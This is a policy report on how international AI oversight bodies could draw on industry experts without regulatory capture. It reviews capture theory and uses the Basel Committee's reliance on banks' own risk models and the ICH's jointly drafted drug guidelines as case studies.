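# Staffing international AI oversight with industry experts without capture

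## Why oversight bodies need industry experts, and what capture means

Public bodies that set safety standards, approve products and inspect companies in technical industries need people who know how the products work, and many of those people work, or used to work, for the same companies. A medicines agency needs scientists who have run drug trials, and a banking supervisor needs people who understand the models that banks use to estimate their losses. Scholars have argued since at least the 1950s about how a regulator can get that knowledge without giving an industry control over its own rules. The panels and institutes that governments and the United Nations have created since 2023 to assess advanced artificial intelligence face the same difficulty, as would any stronger international body that followed them.

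Unusually few organisations hold the knowledge needed to judge AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of the field, reports that companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also disclose less than they once did. Several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now come without published training code, dataset sizes or training times. A university researcher may be as well trained as a company engineer but lack the facts needed to judge why such a model behaves as it does. The people best placed to judge the newest models are therefore mostly current or former employees, or outsiders who depend on the companies for money or access.

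Excluding all industry experts can leave a regulator without knowledge it needs. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) quotes an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on why the agency brought companies in before it drafted a rule. Otherwise, the official said, staff would look things up in textbooks and write ridiculous rules, because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". The legal scholar Dorit Reiss (2014) argues more generally that close ties can give a regulator better information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, while hostile relations have their own drawbacks. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls some industry participation in AI policy "both inevitable and desirable".

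### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account of what can go wrong, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's coercive power to win subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive of these because newcomers will arrive to share them, so Stigler expected industries with enough political power to seek control over entry.

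Stigler tested his theory on state limits on truck weight. By the early 1930s every US state had such limits, and railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. He predicted tighter limits where railways had most to lose, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. The data fitted his predictions, and the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on stronger roads, and a link between railway interests and weight limits does not show what the railways did to bring the limits about.

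Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it has become the standard reference for the idea. Later writers adopted his method along with his conclusion, looking for the winners from a regulation and inferring that they had arranged it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method would find capture in almost any regulation. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who explained that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed.

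Their own definition is narrower. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- State what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be mistaken.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
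- Show that the industry sought the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A weak rule meets at most the second condition for capture. It may result from a mistake, drift within the agency, a compromise in the legislature or ignorance. The US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, became a widely cited example of capture. Yet *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, summarises a study by Christopher Carrigan that traced part of the agency's pro-industry leaning to voters and elected legislators, who had given it aims that were hard to reconcile. An older textbook case is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which later writers blamed on established broadcasters who wanted to shut out competitors. Moss and a co-author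 went back to the record and found essentially no evidence of this; every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

An official's past or future job in industry does not prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who voted for a series of industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior post at a regulated company. They compare such facts to a son's quarrel with his father a few days before the father's murder, which is good reason to investigate the son but not grounds for convicting him. It takes statistical studies to show whether officials with industry ties decide differently.

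The definition is so strict that almost nothing meets it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, called it "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss real cases. Even for their best American candidate, the board that controlled entry to the airline market until its abolition, they lack sufficient proof of what the airlines did. The first condition is often the hardest to meet. Carpenter has suggested in the online publication ProMarket that the public interest can be inferred from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An international body would have only its founding treaty or mandate to go by, and there is little agreement on what such a text should prioritise for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked about the goals of AI regulation in 17 expert interviews, they collected 14 different answers, and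 only the prevention of harm came up in nearly all the interviews.

Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express in algebra. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that industry influence causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak as long as *B* − *K* − *C* stays at or above *η*, and strong once *C* exceeds *B* − *K* − *η*. Suppose the benefits are 10, the costs 4 and *η* zero. A loss of 3 damages the regulation but still leaves it serving the public, while a loss of 7 leaves the public better off with no regulation, or with a new regulator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so the usual remedy is to repair the regulation.

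Stigler worried mainly about firms that use regulation against their rivals. Carpenter and Moss think firms now more often press for looser rules or weaker enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. This was also the main fear of the AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, though most did not think US AI policy had already been captured.

### Three routes of influence

The most familiar kind of capture is material capture, which works through money or careers. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises, or its staff may hope for better-paid jobs with them. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings institutions, seemed to compete for fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the lender looked sounder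 than it was.

Information capture is influence gained because the regulator depends on the industry for data, methods or analysis. Wagner uses the term more narrowly, for a flood of technical material that exhausts the agency's staff and drives poorer groups out of the process. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed the EPA's limits on toxic air pollutants for over 100 industries, starting from the first drafts of each rule. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the agency had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders before it published a proposal, over a period of nearly four years. Contacts with industry outnumbered those with public interest groups by 170 to one. This kind of influence doesn't require bribery or ambition. EPA staff wanted rules that would survive a challenge in court, and the companies held the technical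 facts and were the most likely to sue.

Cultural capture is influence an industry gains because regulators come to share its outlook, through shared background, status or contact. Kwak cites experiments in which people gave more money and trust to members of their own group, even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff from the new US consumer finance bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but he or she worked for the bank's existing government regulator.

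Kwak concedes that nobody can usually prove that such feelings decided an outcome, since an official who shares the industry's view will also have respectable arguments for it. Carpenter and Moss require cultural capture to meet the same three conditions as any other kind, including intent. The mechanism Wagner describes can also fail the intent condition, because she argues that it works even when companies are not trying to manipulate anyone and officials are determined to resist. So a body can favour an industry for years without meeting the strict definition of capture. This matters less to someone designing a new body than to a historian assigning blame, because dependence and a shared outlook are worth guarding against before anyone can prove harm.

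### Ways to use industry experts, and safeguards

Public bodies draw on industry expertise in several ways, often more than one at a time:

- In consultation, the body asks companies for evidence and then decides by itself. The formal channels that Tai (2019) lists are advisory committees, written comments and hearings; the informal ones include private meetings and social gatherings.
- A body can give industry representatives seats on the committee that drafts its rules. Some bodies go further and give them votes.
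- Hiring turns industry experts into the body's own employees. It also opens a revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, in either direction.
- In a secondment, an employer posts someone to the public body temporarily and keeps that person on its books. The expert's next promotion may still depend on the company.
- Delegation leaves the experts where they are: the regulator transfers checking or certifying work to employees of the regulated company.

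Each of these can create a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could affect how someone carries out a public task. The common safeguards are these:

- A declaration of interests is a written statement of an expert's jobs, shares, grants and other ties. It may be public or confidential, and it reveals a conflict without removing it.
- Recusal means standing aside from a particular decision because of a conflict. It becomes impractical when nearly everyone who understands the subject has the same conflict.
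- Divestment requires experts to sell shares or give up other financial stakes before they serve.
- A cooling-off period is a set time during which a person may not move between regulator and industry, or may not work on a former employer's affairs.
- Balanced membership puts academics, consumer groups or officials from other governments beside the industry's experts, so that no one outlook goes unchallenged.
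- Separating advice from decision lets people with conflicts explain the technical facts while others vote.
- Public money replaces fees or donations from the industry, and with them the fear of losing a paying company.
- In-house capacity is a body's ability to do or check the technical work with its own staff, tools and data.

The safeguards address different routes of influence. Divestment and public money deal with material interests but don't help an agency that cannot interpret a company's data. Moss and Carpenter report more promising evidence for in-house capacity. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared US public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers and found that the more independent agencies had built their own scientific competence. Because he compared only a few agencies, which differ in many other respects, his finding suggests a cause but doesn't isolate it.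 To counter cultural capture, Kwak proposes recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies.

### Five questions for any oversight body

Five questions help compare bodies as different as a committee of central bankers and a nuclear inspectorate. Who supplies the expertise? Who pays for the body and for its experts' time? Who takes the final decision? Which interest rules apply, and do they bind everyone with influence or only the formal members? Did the rules the body produced protect the public, did they shift in the industry's favour, and is there evidence that the industry caused the shift? The last question is the hardest to answer, since an arrangement that looks dangerous on paper may have produced sound rules, and a body with clear conflict rules may still depend entirely on company data.

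The questions about money and decisions apply to governments as well as companies. In work on US mine safety that Moss and Carpenter summarise, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed how the regulator acted, beyond any influence from the mining industry. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues for designing public institutions to resist capture from public as well as private sources. An international technical body depends on member states for its budget, its appointments and often its access to the companies, and a government could use any of these to soften a finding or delay a report. If a frontier AI developer is based in a country that pays a large share of the budget, the company and the government may want the same thing, and public funding would then give little protection against capture.

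## The Basel Committee: regulators decide, banks supply the models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for how large a loss a bank must be able to absorb. Its members are 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and none of the banks they supervise has a seat. The industry's only formal role is to comment on drafts. But since 1996 the Committee's standards have let large banks calculate part of their own requirements with models they build and run. The regulators still make the decisions, but they have come to depend on the banks for many of the numbers.

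Central banks set up the Committee in 1974 at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which they own. The BIS pays for the secretariat, whose staff are mostly supervisors on secondment from member authorities, so the Committee needs no money from commercial banks. It decides by consensus. Its standards have no legal force until members write them into their own laws or rulebooks, and members can soften or postpone them in the process. Officials on the Committee are bound by the ethics rules of their home institutions. Banks respond to its consultations openly as banks, so declaring their interests would reveal little.

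### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest, called capital, comes from shareholders and takes the first losses. A bank with 100 in loans and 5 in capital can lose 5 and still repay everyone it owes.

Banks usually want lower capital requirements than regulators do. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) explains that shareholders' money costs a bank more than debt, largely because debt has tax advantages and governments implicitly guarantee it. For a very large bank, a tiny cut in required capital can be worth billions. Some economists, including Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, dispute that more capital would make banking more expensive overall, but banks lobby as though it would.

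The simplest rule would require each bank to hold capital equal to a fixed share of its total assets. *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation* (Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta, 2018), a Bank of England paper, shows what such a rule misses by comparing British and German banks in 1930. Their ratios of capital to total assets were similar, but German banks made long-term loans to industry, while British banks held more assets that they could sell quickly. If those liquid assets are counted as riskless, the British banks were almost a quarter better capitalised. Germany had a banking crisis in 1931 and Britain did not.

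The Committee's first accord, Basel I, applied this idea internationally in 1988. It put each asset into one of five categories with fixed risk weights from 0 to 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and needed capital of at least 8% of that total. A corporate loan of 100, weighted at 100%, required 8 of capital. A mortgage of 100, weighted at 50%, required 4, and government bonds typically required none.

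In Lall's account, the Committee took on capital standards because US regulators wanted to defend American banks against Japanese competition. Hinterschweiger and colleagues add a supervisory reason. US banks were holding fewer safe assets, and regulators suspected a link to American rules, which ignored risk at the time. The US authorities began negotiating a common system with the Bank of England in 1986, and their agreement was critical to the wider accord.

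### How banks' own models entered the rules

Basel I dealt with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Banks also held growing portfolios of bonds, shares and currencies that could lose value overnight, and in 1993 the Committee proposed a standard method for measuring this market risk. Banks objected that their own methods were better, and the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of large international banks, was among the critics. The Committee changed course, and its 1996 amendment let banks calculate their capital requirement for market risk with internal models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The models had to use value-at-risk, a method that the bank JP Morgan had introduced only two years earlier. Hinterschweiger and colleagues describe the amendment as an attempt to codify the practice of "sophisticated" banks.

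Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, here in 1% of ten-day periods. The Committee accepted the banks' estimates but multiplied them by at least three, which the industry disliked, and made banks compare their models with actual results. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a sound model's daily estimate on two or three days. Five such days could raise the multiplier, and ten raised it to four. A model can pass this test for years and still be badly wrong about a crash. Lall points out that by the late 1990s there was already evidence that these models vastly underestimated the probability of extreme events.

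For credit risk, Basel I required the same capital for a loan to a blue-chip company as for an ordinary customer's overdraft, so a bank could move into riskier, higher-interest lending without holding more capital. It could also package loans as securities and move them off its balance sheet. Capital levels, which had risen in the early 1990s, were falling again. In 1998 the IIF urged the Committee to let banks use their own models for credit risk too.

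Many regulators held similar views. After a conference that year of four institutions, including the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that participants expected future regulation to rely less on "specific rules and prescriptions" and more on general principles. The Committee nevertheless decided in 1999 that full credit models were not ready for use in regulation, because there was too little data and no reliable way to validate the models.

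The accord that followed, Basel II, took three rounds of consultation between 1999 and 2004. Its internal ratings-based approach was a compromise, which Hinterschweiger and colleagues break down into steps:

1. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades with its own model.
2. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower in each grade will default within a year.
3. A formula written by the Committee turns that probability into a capital requirement large enough, in theory, for losses to exceed it only once in a thousand years.

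Banks that supervisors approved for the advanced version also estimated how much of a loan they would lose after a default. Banks without models used a standardised approach, with weights that were flat or tied to outside credit ratings.

Under the formula, the capital requirement depends heavily on the bank's own estimate of the probability of default. Suppose a bank lends 100 to a company for two and a half years and would lose 45% of the loan in a default. If the bank puts the yearly probability of default at 1%, the formula gives a default rate of about 14% for such borrowers in a terrible year. It then subtracts the 1% that the bank already expects, multiplies by the 45% loss and adds about a quarter for the length of the loan. The requirement is 0.45 × (0.14 − 0.01) × 1.26, or about 7.4% of the loan. If the bank puts the probability at 0.5% instead, the requirement drops to about 5.6%.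 At 0.03%, the lowest value Basel II allowed, it is about 1.2%.

Such estimates are hard to check. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and puts the yearly probability of default at 0.1% when it is really 0.2%. The bank expects one default a year. A supervisor who sees two learns little, because even a correct estimate of 0.1% would produce two or more defaults in about one year out of four. Defaults also bunch together in recessions, so a run of good years is weaker evidence than it seems. Market-risk models could at least be tested against new results every trading day. An overseer who accepted a frontier AI developer's own estimate of how often its model does something dangerous would be in a position closer to the credit supervisor's, particularly if the danger were rare.

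For operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud and failed systems, the Committee gave banks even more freedom by letting them choose their own method instead of prescribing a formula.

Governments lobbied as well. In 2001 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, objected that the draft would make loans to Germany's small and medium-sized companies more expensive, and the Committee later lowered the capital requirements for such loans. An elected government has every right to defend its small firms, but the result was much the same as successful industry lobbying would have produced.

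### Did the banks capture Basel II?

Lall argues that large international banks hijacked the negotiations. His starting point is the set of aims that the Committee announced for the new accord, which he thinks it missed entirely:

- The overall level of capital in the banking system should at least stay the same. An official impact study in the United States suggested that average minimum requirements would fall by 15.5% at banks on the advanced approach.
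- Competition between banks should become more equal. A 2006 impact study projected a fall of up to 26.7% in requirements for advanced banks and a rise of 1.7% for banks on the standardised approach.
- The rules should cover risks more comprehensively. Yet they had conspicuously little to cover credit derivatives that banks held for trading, and they required negligible capital for highly rated securitised loans, the assets that made the largest losses in the financial crisis of 2007–09.

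He rejects the idea that the United States simply imposed its own interests, since Congress attacked American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage. He has more sympathy for earlier writers who blamed capture, but thinks they could not explain why big banks win and small ones lose, or why a process that consults widely can still end in capture.

Lall's answer is timing. Unelected regulators negotiated Basel II, and their agreement needed no meaningful ratification at home. Under those conditions, he argues, the outcome reflects the preferences of whoever gets involved first. The large banks got involved while the basic design was still open. Smaller banks and borrowers in developing countries had to react to a scheme already centred on internal ratings. If he is right, a public consultation offers little protection after regulators have made the main choices.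 Wagner and her colleagues' findings at the EPA suggest the same.

Kevin Young, a political scientist, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), published in the same journal issue. Young used archives and interviews to examine how bankers lobbied the Committee over Basel II. He found that the banks had extensive access, but that this did not reliably give them influence, and regulators resisted some of what they wanted. The decision on credit models fits this account, since the IIF asked for full models and got a compromise in which the banks supplied the inputs and the Committee wrote the formula.

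Carpenter and Moss's strict test of capture helps show where the disagreement lies. Its first condition is a stated public interest, and the Committee had stated one itself when it promised to keep the overall level of capital at least as high as before.

The second condition, a shift away from that interest, is harder to establish than Lall's percentages suggest, since they are forecasts that regulators compiled before the rules took effect. Hinterschweiger and colleagues note that the Committee scaled up the formula's results so that total requirements across the main member countries would match those of Basel I. The Committee also set temporary floors on how far a bank's requirement could fall in the first years. So it saw the problem and tried to correct the total, but this did not help the small banks that lost ground to large ones.

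The third condition concerns the industry's own part in the shift. The banks certainly sought models, but the evidence that their lobbying brought the models in is weaker, and this is the main point on which Lall and Young disagree. Regulators had their own reasons for wanting capital requirements to reflect risk, they refused the banks' most ambitious request, and at least one government pushed the result in its own direction. Lall's theory explains who benefited, but that is not enough to show who caused the result.

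Information capture describes the case better. Hinterschweiger and colleagues write that the Committee was trying to replicate the best commercial practice in credit modelling, and they give a JP Morgan model as one example. There was no comparable body of expertise outside the industry. Even honest officials with no banker in the room could have adopted the banks' view of good measurement because it was the most advanced available.

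### What the models did to reported risk

The best direct evidence on banks' behaviour comes from Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*. They used balance-sheet data from 2004 to 2010 for 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, all of which won approval to use internal ratings between 2007 and 2010. They compared each bank's reported risk (risk-weighted assets divided by total assets) before and after approval, allowing for the bank's size, its lending, economic growth in its home country and anything that affected all banks in a given year.

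Reported risk fell by 0.029 after approval. For the average bank, this was equivalent to a rise of 0.64 percentage points in its capital ratio without new capital. The effect was large, given that the debate over Basel III, the post-crisis reform, was mostly about changing requirements by some two percentage points.

A fall can be legitimate, because Basel II was meant to reward banks with safer loans, and a better model might show that a bank's loans were safer than the old categories implied. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore looked for patterns that honest improvement would not explain. The decline was larger at weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from looking safe. It was also larger in countries with a weak legal framework for supervision, and where each supervisor had many such banks to watch. The models of weakly capitalised banks were no worse in general, which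 makes accidental error a less likely explanation. These banks also raised their dividends by more than others after approval.

The most troubling comparison is among banks that failed. Reported risk rose before failure, as it should, at banks that had not adopted internal ratings, but not at those that had. Among the adopters, it fell at the weakly capitalised banks.

The authors conclude that part of the decline came from strategic modelling by banks. Their evidence is statistical and indirect. Banks also chose when to apply for approval, so some may have applied when their portfolios were changing anyway. Other work is consistent with their conclusion, though. In 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, asked different banks to assess the same portfolio with their own models, and the implied capital requirements varied widely. That does not prove manipulation, but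 it does mean that a bank's requirement depended partly on who did the calculation.

The most important result for staffing is that the same rules produced a smaller fall in reported risk where supervisors' scrutiny was stronger. In-house capacity therefore made a difference even after the banks had won the right to use their own models. A body that accepts an industry's methods needs enough skilled people to examine how each company uses them.

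On the other side of the case, Hinterschweiger and colleagues present evidence that Basel II may have reduced UK banks' incentives to make higher-risk mortgage loans. Under Basel I, a safe mortgage and a risky one could carry the same risk weight, so a bank earned more by choosing the risky one. They also warn that more detail does not guarantee better measurement. A model's expected squared error is the square of its bias (how wrong it is on average) plus its variance (how much its estimates vary). Extra categories can reduce squared bias, but with only a short run of data they can increase variance by more.

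The same paper gives reason for caution in blaming the crisis on internal ratings. Most internationally active banks were still using Basel I weights to calculate their capital ratios when the crisis struck. Banks were by then using models for trading risk, but mostly not for credit risk. The paper favours using several different measures that compensate for one another's weaknesses, rather than abolishing models or relying on them alone.

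### The output floor and other limits

The Committee took roughly that course. Basel III, which it began publishing in 2010, required more and better capital and added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them for risk. The final part, agreed in December 2017, dealt with banks' models. By then the Committee itself had found a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' risk weights.

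Its main remedy was the output floor. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 on the standardised approach and 50 on its own model. At 8%, it needs capital of 8 by the standardised approach but only 4 by its model. Under the floor, risk-weighted assets from models may not go below 72.5% of the standardised figure. The bank must count 72.5 instead of 50, and 8% of that is 5.8. Its model now saves it 2.2 of capital instead of 4. Lowering the model's result further, for example from 50 to 40, saves no more capital.

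The floor's main advantage is that it works even if supervisors can't find a fault in the model. But it treats accurate models the same as ones that understate risk, so a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model implies has to hold more capital than the risk justifies. This restores some of the bank's old incentive to swap safe loans for riskier ones.

The 2017 agreement also withdrew models where they had the least to go on:

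- Banks may no longer use their own estimates of losses after default for loans to large companies and to other banks, although they may still estimate the probability of default.
- Holdings of shares must use the standardised approach.
- The lowest probability of default that a bank may enter for a company rises from 0.03% to 0.05%.
- Operational risk has a single standard formula, which replaces the banks' own methods.

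These changes count against the stronger version of Lall's argument. In 2011 he judged that Basel III had already failed for the same reasons as Basel II. In 2017, after a crisis had provided the evidence and political pressure to act, the Committee took away much of what he thought the large banks had won. A second contest then began in national capitals, where the standards had to become law.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

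The United States has taken the longest. In 2023 its regulators proposed a version of the final standards that they estimated would raise capital requirements by 16% for the affected bank holding companies. Banks campaigned hard against it. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the rise to 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the regulators replaced both with new proposals. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) forecasts that overall capital in the banking system would fall modestly but remain well above its pre-crisis level.

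The new US plan would still restrict banks' use of their own models. Large banks currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would require only one calculation and abolish the "advanced approaches", which rely on banks' own models of credit and operational risk. Banks could still model market risk, but they would use expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of value-at-risk, which takes less account of extreme events. Large American banks would thus lose their credit models and still need slightly less capital, because regulators can also lower a requirement by changing the standard weights.

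It is hard to say whether bank lobbying explains the turn from a proposed 16% rise to a modest cut. A presidential election came between the proposals, and the new administration favoured lighter regulation, so voters and banks pushed in the same direction. The Federal Reserve Board has scheduled a vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). As of May, the plan had no deadline for implementation (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

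The European Union has applied everything except the market-risk rules since January 2025. It postponed those for two years, the longest delay its law allowed. In June 2026 the Commission adopted a temporary adjustment for the three years from January 2027, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) describes the adjustment's multiplier for banks whose requirements would rise under the new rules. These banks use the new method of measurement but scale the result down to match their old requirement, which in effect postpones the increase.

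The United Kingdom starts applying Basel 3.1 on 1 January 2027, a year later than planned, and its rules for market-risk models follow on 1 January 2028. The output floor rises in stages to 72.5% by 2030, according to Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?*. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, will stop banks from using internal ratings for loans that depend on rental income from property. Banks will have to use the standardised approach for these loans or apply to use categories that the regulator defines.

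British and European regulators have both openly explained their delays. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) cites competitiveness, growth and uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would act. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* refers to delays elsewhere and the need to keep EU banks competitive. Each authority was protecting its own banks from rivals under looser rules. Each delay gave the others a further reason to wait, and the Committee has no power to stop this.

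## The ICH: drug companies and regulators write guidelines together

Unlike banks, which have no seat on the Basel Committee, drug companies helped to found the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines on how to test and manufacture medicines. Company experts draft the guidelines with scientists from government agencies. Since 2012, only the regulators have made the final decision on whether to adopt them.

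A company needs a government's approval before it can sell a new medicine, and ICH guidelines describe the evidence the company should present. They cover questions such as how long to test the drug in animals, how many patients to treat in trials and how to show that a tablet keeps its strength in storage. The ICH has issued about 70 of them, according to *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a staff manual of the US Food and Drug Administration.

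The guidelines are not law, but companies can rarely ignore them. *Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (Stéphanie Dagron, 2012) points out that European agencies treat them as "quasi-binding" and that a company must justify any departure. European law also requires companies to use the ICH's standard application form, which links all the guidelines.

### Three regions, three sets of tests

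Until the middle of the twentieth century, most governments required little of a company that wanted to sell a new drug. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries around 1960, governments began to demand proof of safety, efficacy and quality, but each wrote its own requirements. A company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States, Europe and Japan might have to repeat trials on people and animals to satisfy each regulator. This was expensive, and some medicines reached patients late or not at all.

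The European Community had already begun to align its members' rules. In April 1990 regulators from the Community, the United States and Japan met the associations of research-based drug companies from the same three regions, at the Brussels offices of the European association, EFPIA. Together they set up what was then the International Conference on Harmonisation.

Three regulators and three industry associations founded the ICH with equal standing. Each had two seats on the Steering Committee, which chose the topics and adopted the guidelines. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) ran the secretariat at its Geneva headquarters. *ICH Prepares for Major Reform* (Milmo, 2015) explains that IFPMA also signed the ICH's contracts because the ICH was not a legal entity. The research-based industry was the main funder, according to *ICH seeks independence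 from innovator industry funds, more members and legal status* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The World Health Organization (WHO), Canada and a group of smaller European countries could observe but not vote. Patients had no seat, and neither did the makers of generics, the cheaper copies that other firms sell once a patent expires.

Dagron found no common rules on conflicts of interest for the experts who drafted the guidelines. Regulators' experts followed the rules of their home agencies, while the industry's experts had none. ICH documents instructed experts to reflect "the views and policies of the co-sponsor they represent". Everyone involved knew which experts worked for companies, but declarations of shares or of work on particular products could still have been useful, since a testing standard may suit one company's drug better than another's.

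### How a guideline is made

Each year, members propose topics for guidelines. The Management Committee, which includes both regulators and industry associations, ranks the proposals, and the Assembly of all members decides which to take up. A small informal group then writes a concept paper defining the problem and scope, and its members usually go on to form the expert working group.

A rapporteur leads the drafting and typically comes from the organisation that proposed the topic, so a company scientist can hold the post. As of September 2024, EFPIA supplied two rapporteurs and more than 60 experts across the working groups. Each group has a regulatory chair, who must come from a government agency. The chair monitors the timetable, takes unresolved disputes to the Management Committee and, if the rapporteur is not a regulator, can call meetings for regulators only.

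The guideline then goes through five steps:

1. The working group writes a draft by consensus. Industry and government experts do this together, and the lead expert of each organisation signs on its behalf.
2. All members of the Assembly, including the industry associations, agree on the technical document (step 2a). The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline (step 2b).
3. Regulators publish the draft in their own regions and collect comments. The working group revises the text, again with its industry experts. The lead expert of each organisation then signs the revision, according to the FDA manual.
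4. The regulators adopt the final guideline. Industry associations have no vote.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own laws and procedures.

Company experts thus help to write the text at steps 1 and 3, and the regulators can refuse it at steps 2b and 4.

In April 2025, the ICH published a draft guideline on stability testing, which concerns how long a medicine keeps its quality. The draft was meant to replace several older guidelines, and most comments were due by the end of July (*New Guideline for Stabilities*, 2025). The final version, with several changes, appeared on 26 November 2026, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), a news item from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Regulators can now implement it.

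A vote at the end of such a process gives less power than it appears to, because the industry and the regulators have already agreed on a complete text by the time the public can comment. Similarly, the Basel Committee had settled the basic design of Basel II before smaller banks reacted to it. After step 4, the FDA may make only minor editorial changes, and anything more substantial needs new approval from all the ICH parties.

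The FDA therefore does its checking early. While a working group is drafting, the FDA's representatives must consult an internal group of senior scientists from the offices concerned. Other senior experts review the text before anyone signs, and each office may then get two weeks for a final review. Similar in-house expertise made bank supervisors more effective against weak bank models. An agency without it would have the same vote but might not notice what a draft leaves out. An international AI body would face the same risk if it let frontier AI developers help draft its testing standards.

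The founding regulators (the FDA, the European Commission and the Japanese authorities) may also each send two experts to a working group, while most other members may send one. In May 2021, 58% of the 759 experts came from the founding members or from Canada and Switzerland, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). So the guidelines reflect the priorities of a few governments as well as those of the companies.

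### The reforms of 2012 and 2015

Regulators gained the exclusive right to adopt guidelines in 2012, before the better-known reform of 2015. The Steering Committee agreed to this because regulators are responsible for public health. They could then adopt a guideline without the industry's agreement, although everyone still aimed for consensus.

On 23 October 2015 the ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law and took its present name. Lindström-Gommers, a European Commission official who chaired the new Assembly, writes in *ICH Reform* (2016) that the 2015 changes were meant to separate regulators more clearly from the companies they regulate, make the ICH more open, widen its membership, give it a legal identity and make it less dependent on industry money.

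The Assembly replaced the Steering Committee as the ICH's highest authority. It decides by consensus and votes only if consensus fails. Each member then has one vote, but industry associations may not vote on guidelines. They can vote on other matters, such as the admission of members. The three founding associations also keep permanent seats on the Management Committee, which recommends topics and oversees the working groups.

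To join, a regulator must have attended ICH meetings regularly, supplied experts and implemented three basic guidelines, on stability testing, manufacturing and the conduct of clinical trials. An industry association must be global, and its members must be subject to ICH guidelines. These conditions let in the generics makers, whom the original arrangement had left out. They also require a country to adopt some existing ICH guidelines before it can vote on anything new.

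ICH membership grew from eight at the end of the founding period to 25 by June 2026, with 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Regulators from China, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among those that have joined. In 2021, six of the 18 members were industry associations. Patient organisations with an international reach can apply to be observers but not members. IFPMA, which once ran the secretariat, is now also an observer and can send experts to working groups but cannot vote (IFPMA, 2024).

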